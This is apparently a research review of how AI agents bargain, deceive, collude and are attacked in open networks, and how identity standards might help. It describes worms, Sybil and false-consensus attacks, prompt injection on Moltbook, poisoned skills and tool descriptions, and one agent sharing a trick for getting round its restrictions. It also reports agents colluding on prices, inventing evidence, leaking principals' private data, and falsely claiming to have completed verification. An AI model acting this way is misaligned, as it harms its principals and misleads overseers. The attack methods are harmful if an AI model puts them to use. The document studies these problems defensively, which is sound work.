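| Outcome | Seller's cash and beans | Buyer's cash and beans |
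|---|---|---|
| No deal | $40 | $30 |
| 5 beans at $5 each | $45 | $45 |
| 10 beans at $3 each | $30 | $80 |

Suppose the buyer uses the excuse about its payment software and offers $3 each for all ten beans. The beans are worth $40 to the seller, so accepting would leave it $10 worse off than walking away. The offer may still look like a complete success, because the seller has no cash and $30 is all the money the buyer has.

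When GPT-5.1 bargained with a copy of itself 1,000 times without these tactics, neither side ever made a loss. When the buyer used them, GPT-5.1 as the seller took a loss in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues are right that even GPT-5.1's rate of one loss in 200 matters for an agent that handles many payments, but it is too low to support their claim that the tactics "reliably" succeeded. An attacker can also reuse the tactics that work, so an average over thousands of different tactics may understate the danger.

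Their explanation is a hypothesis that the experiment doesn't test directly. People write most of the text that models learn from, judge which answers are safe, and devise most of the attacks used in testing. Training may therefore prepare a model for tricks that work on people but not for ones that a person would laugh at. In that case, a helpful model goes along with the story. The models resisted familiar tactics, which fits this account. General ability probably matters too, because a seller that reliably compares each offer with $4 can ignore the story.

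### Deals that close on poor terms

Avoiding a loss is a low standard, since a seller that accepts $4.01 per bean meets it but gains almost nothing. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up with newer models, measures the share of the available gain that an agent wins for its user. If b is the most the buyer would pay and s is the least the seller would accept, a buyer that pays p scores (b − p)/(b − s). With the limits from the bean game, a buyer that pays $7.80 scores 0.05.

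Four models acted as buyers against a seller running on Gemini 3 Flash. They nearly always closed the deal, but all four scored at or close to zero. GPT-4.1 mostly failed to gather information or push back. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually gathered information and pushed back, but still got poor terms in about 90% of the tasks. The newer models seem somewhat less prone to taking whatever comes first, but this hasn't gotten them much better prices. Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 to fight for the user raised its score by only 0.12.

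One possible reason is that agents treat their limit as a target. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so a price just below that limit could look like a success. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where older models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept any price within their budget, and they got smaller discounts than agents with tight ones. Part of that difference arises because a buyer with little money can't agree to a high price. But some of the weaker models paid more than the list price, often after the seller had asked for their budget and they had revealed it.

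Agents also make concessions when they are the sellers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each negotiated with several buyers at once and closed 68% and 64% of their deals, respectively, but kept little of the margin. Training may help. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that models with only 4 billion parameters, trained to negotiate, performed nearly as well as much larger GPT models and sometimes better.

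### Where agents bargain well

The strongest results come from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer. The two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The paper tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

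| Group of models | Share of the possible gain achieved | Contracts that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Middle (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Weakest (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

The strongest models therefore found almost the best possible contracts and never signed one at a loss. They took more rounds than the average of 1.25 that ideal bargainers would have needed, but software can easily exchange a few extra messages. For the weakest group, Liang and Xu recommend checking the profit automatically before the agent can accept a contract.

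In Liang and Xu's experiment, Google's models split the gain about evenly with copies of themselves, but in Microsoft's test Gemini 3 Flash won almost nothing from a seller running on the same model. Much of the difference must come from the set-up. Liang and Xu told both agents the seller's production cost and the profit formulas, so the buyer could work out the lowest price the seller could accept, whereas Microsoft kept each side's limit private. An insurer's agent dealing with an unknown towing firm is closer to Microsoft's buyer.

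A weak model can still bargain poorly when it knows the other side's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini increasing amounts of information about their opponent. Partial information helped GPT-5 a little and GPT-4o mini not at all. With nearly complete information, both models had an accurate picture of the opponent, but GPT-5 won about five times as much of the gain as GPT-4o mini.

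Performance also depends on the task. Microsoft's agents did much better at arranging meetings than at haggling over prices, and Gemini 3 Flash combined a good result with careful work in 90% of the scheduling tasks. All of Microsoft's scores come from tests against a single opponent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that when a language model plays the counterparty, the outcome depends partly on which model it is.

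### When one side has the stronger model

Zhu and colleagues measured how much money an owner loses by using a weaker agent. They used bargains between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less for the same goods, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. All these models are old, and the comparison uses only the 39 negotiations that every pair completed.

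Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded on Slack without human approval. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get an agent using Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

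The people with Opus agents did better than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

The people with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Participants were trading with colleagues, and perhaps they cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. They rated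 the deals after seeing the results of all four runs. A customer who sees only one settlement from an insurer would have even less to compare it with.

A stronger model doesn't always get better terms from a model made by another company. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Qwen3-Max's contracts were efficient, but it secured a small share of the gain they produced. Project Deal could not have shown this, because both of its models came from Anthropic.

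Instructions had different effects in the two studies. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after the researchers controlled for higher asking prices. Liang and Xu instead gave each agent a number for its patience. At 0.9, a deal worth $100 now is worth $90 a round later, and at 0.4 it is worth $40. These numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gain. But each agent knew the other's number and had no reason to doubt it. An agent dealing with a stranger can't assume it has such reliable information.

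### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

If the garage's agent quotes $1,400 for a bumper that normally costs $900, it may have misread the catalogue or have an old price list, or the garage may have told it to overcharge. The insurer's agent receives the same message in each case. A strange excuse isn't proof of an attack either, since some honest buyers use software that caps what they can pay.

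*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a villager each night and pretend to be innocent during the day. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and why, and the other players judge the statement. Researchers can use the private records to tell whether a player hid a fact on purpose or was unsure. The other players never see these records, just as the insurer's agent never sees why the garage quoted $1,400.

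The players were poor at detecting lies, and the werewolves won 70 of the 100 games. By the paper's counts, observers judged 57% of statements correctly, although the paper gives the figure as 52%. Speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so calling every statement a lie would have been more accurate. The labels are doubtful, because ordinary villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, probably counting cautious or incomplete answers. The paper's figures also conflict in other places, so they support only the broad conclusion that the players could barely tell lies from honest statements. Honest mistakes also drew suspicion. The Doctor, who is on the villagers' side and tries to protect one player each night, was suspected more after failing than after succeeding.

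Microsoft found that when the counterparty tried to manipulate them, agents refused more often in price negotiations than in scheduling, where only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused regularly. A pushy meeting request may be too ordinary for agents to treat as an attack.

An agent doesn't always need to know the other party's motive. The bean seller should refuse $3 whether or not the buyer's software has a limit, because the price is below $4. When the value of the deal depends on a claim, such as the condition of a used part, the agent needs evidence from another source. *BazaarBench* (2026) compares what agents say in a marketplace with recorded ownership and item condition. Such a record can show that a claim is false, but not whether the seller lied. Earlier dealings may help with that, if the agent can connect them to the same party.

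### One persuasive voice in a group

Asking several agents doesn't remove the problem if one of them is hostile. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), a group of models answers a question, then reads each other's arguments and revises its answers over several rounds. One member argues for a wrong answer and can draft several arguments to find a more persuasive one. The researchers track the group's accuracy and how often the others agree with the adversary. Growing agreement suggests that the adversary is persuading them, whereas accuracy could also fall because the debate confused everyone.

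A persuasive false argument can beat a correct one in a single exchange. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found this in tests of five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same family of models to argue and to judge. The judge was sometimes highly confident in its mistake. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that weaker models struggle to assess the quality of other agents' reasoning. Its debates were most valuable when the group overturned a wrong consensus, but this was rare.

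Leading models may resist manipulation better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the fake awards in Magentic Marketplace. But in that experiment, the model could ask competing restaurants about their menus and prices. If the insurer's agent asks three unfamiliar garages whether a part needs replacing, it may have no independent information to check their arguments against.

### Agents that cooperate against someone else

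Two agents can also serve their own principals well at a third party's expense. If two garages' agents both quote the insurer high prices and neither undercuts the other, both garages earn more, so neither has much reason to intervene. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. More recently, Claude Opus 5 reportedly colluded in the vending simulation. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could also coordinate through hidden meanings in messages that look ordinary to a monitor. The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations, so it shows that collusion is possible but not how common it is between real companies' agents. The insurer would also struggle to prove collusion, because two honest garages with similar costs might send the same quotes.

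## How do attacks and errors spread through an open network of agents?

A towing firm's agent may deal with hundreds of insurers and garages in a month. An attacker who gains control of it could send messages to all of them from an agent they already know. Mistakes can spread the same way when one agent repeats another's false claim. Testing one or two agents at a time doesn't show how far an attack or a mistake would spread.

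In laboratory tests from 2026, a single message could spread through a whole group of agents. On the public internet, researchers have mostly found spam, scams and poisoned add-ons, which can reach many agents without passing from one to the next.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live platform inside the company, carried out to test the system by trying to make it fail. More than 100 agents, each representing a human, ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer woke each agent every few minutes so it could act without waiting for its human. The agents posted in a public forum, sent private messages, arranged meetings, traded goods and made payments from a wallet. Each agent had to wait 30 minutes between posts. Agents also voted on each other's contributions, and those with low scores lost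 access to some tools. When the tests began, the agents already had weeks of conversations and established reputations.

Microsoft could have shut down the whole platform, so under Reid and colleagues' tiers it was closer to the federated garage marketplace than to a fully open system.

One attack was an agent worm, a message that makes each agent that receives it pass it on to others. The researchers sent it to one agent in a test group of six and presented it as a game. Each agent disclosed private data from its principal's wallet, picked another agent from the directory and forwarded the message. After reaching all six, the worm returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for, and may have left the agents unable to do other work.

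In a second attack, the attacker got a reputable agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, but the accuser wrote 108 of them, so the claim looked more widely supported than it was. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, so the attack put only other agents' reputations at risk.

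The false-consensus attack was a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent parties, and it exploited agents that tried to be careful. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the victims about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm the story, so a victim that checked with them was asking the attacker again. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been writing to, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another victim added text from the attacker to its own permanent instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the logs did not support this.

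Some agents refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." A second opinion is useful only if the first party did not choose who gives it. An insurer's agent checking a towing firm's licence should therefore look up the regulator's address itself rather than use the one in the firm's message.

In the last attack, the attacker wanted personal details that a principal had entrusted to an agent, but never contacted that agent. The attacker told a second agent that it was responsible for helping the first one settle in and for reporting back. The second agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and nothing in it pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, it obtained a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and passed them to the attacker. Neither agent saw the whole attack, and only someone who could follow the messages across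 the network would have seen where the request came from.

Like the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, these examples show what can happen but not how often. Microsoft reports that many agents complied with the false auditors but doesn't give a rate. It also doesn't identify which attacks worked on which models, even though GPT-4o is much older than the GPT-5 versions.

### A few agents began to resist

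A few agents became more cautious without being specifically told to. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although it had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. After the attacks became a topic in the forum, another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, new agents adopted these norms before being attacked themselves.

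This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare the platform with a copy without the statement, so they can't show how much of the resistance the statement caused. The statement also gained attention through the same forum and votes as the false accusation, which was presented as a security warning too. A platform that encouraged agents to repeat every warning would make smear campaigns easier. Agents would need to distinguish general advice, such as not sharing wallet data, from accusations that require evidence.

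### When does a worm keep spreading?

Researchers had built agent worms before Microsoft's test. In 2024 Lee and Tiwari described Prompt Infection, a malicious prompt that copied itself between cooperating agents. Two later laboratory studies describe worms that persist in files. *AgentWorm* (2026), first released as ClawWorm, describes a worm that writes itself into the configuration file an agent loads at start-up, so it survives a restart. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that cross between different agent platforms, so using a less common product may not protect an owner.

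Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on a threshold that epidemiologists have studied since Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 work on infectious disease. If each compromised agent contacts k others, and each of those complies with probability p, then each compromised agent compromises kp more on average. The number of new cases grows if kp is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

In a hypothetical example, a worm starts with 100 compromised agents, and 40% of the agents it contacts comply (p = 0.4). If each compromised agent contacts three others (k = 3), kp is 1.2. If the platform limits each agent to two contacts, kp falls to 0.8.

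| Round | New cases with 3 contacts each (kp = 1.2) | New cases with 2 contacts each (kp = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 80 |
| 5 | 249 | 33 |
| 10 | 619 | 11 |
| 20 | 3,834 | 1 |

A small change in the number of contacts therefore makes a large difference after a few rounds. With two contacts each, the worm is below the threshold, but the 100 original cases still lead to about 400 more before it disappears. With three contacts each, the worm is above the threshold but can still die out by chance. If it starts from a single agent, the probability that all three contacts refuse is 0.6³, or about 22%. Including later rounds, the worm dies out about 56% of the time.

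Because of this threshold, even a low failure rate may not be enough to stop a worm. If 1% of agents comply, a worm can grow once each compromised agent contacts more than 100 others, which software can easily do. Limiting the number of messages an agent can send lowers k even if the model is no better at resisting.

In Microsoft's test, every agent complied but forwarded the worm to only one other agent, so kp was exactly 1 and the worm went round in a circle without multiplying.

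### How real networks differ from the formula

The simple calculation assumes that all compromised agents spread the worm equally. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found very uneven spread in a laboratory experiment where agents infected one another through material they shared. Among agents infected early enough to have about 20 steps left, 43% infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the new infections. This pattern, which epidemiologists call superspreading, makes outbreaks harder to predict, because a worm may die out several times before it reaches a widely read agent and spreads. It also means that screening what the most widely read agents publish could prevent a disproportionate share of infections.

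The calculation also assumes that the worm never runs out of new agents to infect, but in a real network a growing share of contacts are already compromised. With kp at 1.2 and random contacts, new cases start to fall once more than about a sixth of the agents have caught the worm. The fall starts later if owners clean their agents but leave them vulnerable, because the worm can then infect them again. Fast clean-up still helps because it gives a compromised agent less time to contact others. *AgentWorm* includes clean-up in its model of spread, and *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats recovery as part of an epidemic.

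Agents may receive the same request more than once. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 78% of the time. Attempts are rarely independent in practice, but rewording a refused request can work, as it did with the agent Ash in *Agents of Chaos*.

The message can also change as it spreads. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026) reported on an experiment with ideas that agents adopt and then pass on. According to 量子位's *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒”* (2026), a Chinese account of the same study, the researchers planted an idea in one member of a team of six programming agents. That agent could then only send private messages to the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if it wrote the idea into its long-term memory as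 its own view or goal, so polite agreement did not count.

Harmless ideas, such as protecting whales, spread through several kinds of model, while dangerous ones spread less easily and their spread depended more on the model. Some ideas survived 20 rounds of transmission, and a few variants became more infectious than the original, for example by replacing blunt orders with gentle persuasion. An infected agent could also persuade another to store the idea in the file that defines its identity, so that it returned after someone cleared the conversation. However, a warning in the agents' instructions about ideas that include a request to pass them on almost stopped the spread. Privacy instructions had only a weak effect in *Got a Secret?*, perhaps because an inappropriate disclosure is harder to recognise than a request to recruit others. A warning against one kind of worm may not work against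 another whose purpose is better hidden.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Humans could not post directly and were supposed to take part through their agents, many of which ran on OpenClaw. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over nine days. Half of the posts that received a comment had one within 16 seconds, far too soon for a human moderator to have checked the post first. The site kept growing, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) later studied more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

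Attacks on Moltbook began almost as soon as it launched. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found that 506 of them (2.6%) contained instructions for the agents reading them. One account wrote 60 of these posts, nearly all identical, to get other agents to upvote its posts and follow certain accounts.

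Zhang and colleagues found 15,915 attacks over their longer period. Only 3.7% were prompt injections, while 31.9% were social engineering (attempts to manipulate agents by persuasion). Most of the rest were commands for agents to run on the site's programming interface. Riegler and Gautam had counted only 28 such commands. Both teams searched for patterns in the text, but their totals differ so much that their categories are probably not comparable. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) used a broader measure and found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained wording that could lead another agent to act, but this would include much harmless advice.

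These figures all count attempts, and it is much less clear how many succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.9% of responses to attack posts were compliant, 7.5% were defensive and 17.0% discussed the post as philosophy. An agent that writes a compliant reply has not necessarily carried out the request. Riegler and Gautam call manipulation between agents effective, but their counts don't show that it is.

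Zhang and colleagues conclude that persuasion worked better than technical attacks. They base this partly on the highest-scoring posts, which urged agents to free themselves from human control. One post had 730,718 upvotes, almost 27 times the number of agents in the data. Such scores are weak evidence of how many agents a post convinced, especially since another post on the site explained how to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

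It is also unclear how much of this was agents attacking agents. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register unlimited agents, and humans could post while pretending to be agents. The Decoder reported that owners could tell their agents exactly what to post. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination among 13.7% of agents, including 136 accounts that together posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler later described people manipulating the bots as well as bots manipulating each other. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people will attack agents as soon as they can reach them, but weaker evidence about what agents do on their own.

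Wiz also discovered that Moltbook's database lacked a basic access rule, which left it open to anyone. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the site's code. The database exposed login tokens for every agent, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Anyone could have taken over any account or edited any post, and so put instructions in front of thousands of agents at once without needing a worm.

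Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the maintainer closed the last gap just over three hours later, at 01:00. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same flaw. Wiz notes that the exposure casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that time. That period covers all the data in Riegler and Gautam's report and the first days of Zhang and colleagues' study.

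Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, and Moltbook's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). A day later, Curry wrote in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* (2026) that it was unclear whether Meta would keep the site open or use it only for research.

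### Poisoned tools and skills

A poisoned tool can reach everyone who installs it, without having to spread from agent to agent as a worm does. Agent users often download "skills", packages of instructions and code that let an agent do a particular job. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a security group had found 14 fake skills uploaded within days to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer, and one reached the site's front page.

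The number of malicious plugins found later rose to 336, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Some stole passwords while posing as trading bots. These counts come from real marketplaces, but they don't show how likely a user was to install a malicious skill without the total number of skills and downloads.

MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, carry a similar risk. The public catalogue of known security flaws gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. That number doesn't measure attacks, and it probably rose partly because more people were looking for flaws. An attacker doesn't always need a flaw in the code. Agents read each tool's description to decide when and how to use it, so someone who controls the description can add instructions to it. A virus scanner that checks only the code would miss them. Chen and colleagues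 warn that descriptions can also change after installation, so a tool that was safe when approved may not be safe a month later. Microsoft adds that a malicious server can override the behaviour of trusted servers connected to the same agent.

Suppose the insurer and fifty garages all use the same skill to read invoices, and a thief takes over the skill developer's account. The next update could make all their agents leak bank details without any agent sending another a harmful message, so limits on contact between agents would not help. In terms of the threshold, the skill acts like a superspreader with as many contacts as it has users.

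An incident in early 2026 came close to this. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, describes how an attacker compromised the package for Cline, a programming agent, so that it also installed OpenClaw with full access. The compromised package reached about 4,000 machines before anyone noticed. The installed agents could have received further instructions, but there was no sign that they spread the infection. Lemmer-Webber does not count this as a worm but predicts that a real one will soon follow.

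Behaviour can spread between agents through shared pages even without an attacker. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to TechSpot, one agent successfully used a trick for getting around its restrictions 14 minutes after another agent had posted it.

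### Many owners, one model

Agents that run on the same model can also fail at the same moment, even if they have no contact and share no tools. In the closed systems described in the second section, the deployer could find out which agents shared a model. In an open network, many companies may depend on a single model without knowing it, because A2A doesn't reveal which model another agent uses.

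Suppose 1,000 agents receive the same malicious message and each has a 1% chance of obeying it. If their failures are independent, about ten obey. Now suppose they all run on one model with the same instructions, and one in every 100 malicious messages makes all 1,000 agents obey while the rest have no effect. Both cases average ten failures per message, so they can't be told apart by their average success rate. An attacker can also test messages on a private copy of the model and send only the one that works.

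Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. They have different instructions, tools and memories, and even two agents on the same model can respond differently, as Doug and Mira did in *Agents of Chaos*. But different models also make some of the same mistakes, as the second section described. Most of the evidence of this comes from tests of models rather than from real companies' agents, so nobody can say with much confidence how large a simultaneous failure would be.

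Shared software has the same effect as a shared model. Soon after OpenClaw's launch, an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, including one that let an attacker take over a machine after a single click. Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked passwords and keys within a week. Chen and colleagues note that audits between April and September 2025 also found exploitable weaknesses in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other widely used programming agents. A company using the same software would have had these weaknesses whichever model it chose.

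Agreement between honest strangers can therefore mislead an agent just as agreement between copies can in a closed system. If three garages' agents run on one model, the insurer may get little more than one opinion repeated three times, much as the victims of the false auditors did, although here nobody intended to deceive it.

Using a variety of models limits the largest failures but can make small ones more common. If the 1,000 agents were split evenly between ten models, each vulnerable to its own 1% of messages, up to 10% of messages would compromise some agents, but each would compromise only 100 of them. This is usually better for the network, because the other 900 can keep working and help detect the problem. But an individual owner has little reason to choose a weaker or more expensive model for the sake of variety.

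## How can an agent learn whom it is dealing with?

When three agents vouch for a towing firm, the insurer needs to know whether three companies stand behind them or only one. The false auditors in Microsoft's test succeeded partly because their victims couldn't tell. An agent that meets a stranger has four separate things to find out:

- Is this the same agent as before?
- Who answers for it?
- What has that person or company authorised it to do?
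- Will it behave well?

Digital signatures can help to establish who an agent is, whom it acts for and what it is authorised to do, but not whether it will behave well. Agents mostly have to judge that by reputation, which is easy to fake where new identities are easy to create. By late 2026 most of the technical standards for identifying agents existed, but outside payments no widely trusted organisation vouched for agents.

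### One booking, step by step

The policyholder from the first section has broken down abroad, and the insurer's agent has found a towing firm's agent on an unfamiliar domain. The insurer wants to know that a licensed firm will do the work, and the firm wants to know that the insurer will pay.

Both can use digital signatures, which rely on a pair of keys. The owner signs a text with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the text afterwards, the check fails.

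The exchange begins with the towing firm's agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include the agent's name, description, skills and network addresses, but the provider and the signature are optional, so a valid card may not name a company. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, warns that anyone who tampers with a card can redirect the insurer's messages to another server or remove a login requirement. Signing cards and checking signatures are both optional in AG2.

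*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how signing works. The firm's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, so that both sides work on identical text. It signs this text and attaches the signature and a link to the public key. The insurer's software rebuilds the standard form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

A fraudster could copy an honest firm's card, change only the message address, sign the result and link to the fraudster's own key, and the signature would be valid. Ghumare therefore advises deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes signed cards as a way to verify identity, which is true only if the insurer already knows whose key it is.

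The insurer's agent therefore needs evidence from someone other than the towing firm. Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) can help. A decentralised identifier (DID) points to a document containing its owner's public keys. Anyone can create thousands of DIDs without asking a central authority, so a DID alone shows only that the same key holder has returned. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of an identifier. The transport regulator could sign one stating that this DID belongs to a particular company that holds a towing licence valid until June.

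The insurer's agent checks the regulator's signature on the credential, then sends a random number for the firm's agent to sign. A valid signature shows that the firm's agent holds the private key and has not just copied the credential. The credential provides principal binding, a verifiable link between an agent's identity and an accountable person or organisation. This link is only as reliable as the regulator's checks.

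Next, the insurer's agent has to show that it is allowed to commit the insurer's money. It presents a mandate, signed by the insurer, to book one tow for this claim before midnight for up to $300. The mandate names the agent's key, so other agents can't use the mandate. If the agent passes the booking to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's mandate should be no broader than the agent's own. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, the connecting program may be a coordinating service working for somebody else, so the firm may need to identify both.

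Suppose the tow costs $420. A2A lets the firm's agent pause the task until it receives authorisation, and the insurer's agent can pass the request to an employee. Ghumare stresses that the pause does not authorise anything, and that neither side should assume an approval covers later messages about the same task. Passwords and keys should go through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain can read the messages passed along it.

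The firm's agent should check the mandate again just before sending the truck. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Revoking a credential is harder than issuing one, because strangers may already hold copies. They could ask the issuer before every deal whether the credential is still valid, but then the issuer would learn about all their deals, and a fault at the issuer could stop the deals. Many decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly. If the regulator's credential lasts one day, a thief who steals the firm's key can use the credential for at most a day after the regulator stops renewing it. Reid and colleagues note that frequent renewal works poorly for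 agents that run for a long time.

| What the insurer wants to know | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same agent as before? | A signature with the same key | The firm may have changed the model or its instructions, or a thief may have the key |
| Who answers for it? | A credential that links the key to a company | The issuer may have checked badly |
| What may it do? | A signed mandate with limits and an expiry date | The principal may have withdrawn it |
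| Will it behave well? | Past conduct, if the insurer can find a reliable record | The agent may act differently this time |

Even if every check succeeds, an attacker may have taken over the towing firm's agent through prompt injection an hour earlier, and the agent would still sign its messages with the same valid key. In *Intent, Not Identity*, Reyzelman (2026) compares the web's new identity systems to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

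### What companies were using in late 2026

Identification has advanced furthest in payments. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates. An intent mandate records what a user wants and on what conditions, so that an agent can buy it while the user is away. A cart mandate records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price, and a payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google Cloud and PayPal are combining AP2 with A2A, so that agents can discuss a purchase through A2A and authorise the payment through AP2.

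Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe have systems similar to Mastercard's Agent Pay. Payment companies had a head start because banks already check who their customers are and can refuse a payment. A mandate can settle a dispute about what the customer approved, but it is no evidence that the seller will deliver.

Web Bot Auth addresses the more general problem of recognising automated visitors to a website. A bot signs each request with a private key and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its operator's domain, so a site can check which service sent the request (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Without a signature, the site has to rely on the name the bot gives, which anyone can copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025, and Visa and Mastercard chose the same method to recognise shopping agents.

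This identifies the service but not the customer. If thousands of the insurer's customers use the same assistant and one of them submits false claims through it, the insurer sees only the assistant. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes this as a general problem in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), since agents act for millions of people but hide them from the sites they visit. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare has proposed a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code for each user that would let a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition whose members are unnamed is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

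DIDs and verifiable credentials are mature as standards, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer for agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but have no incentive to do so for agents that people run themselves. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. But a standard Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a domain, and a fraudster can get one for a fraudulent site. To tell the insurer who answers for an agent, an issuer would have to check companies or people, which is slower and more expensive.

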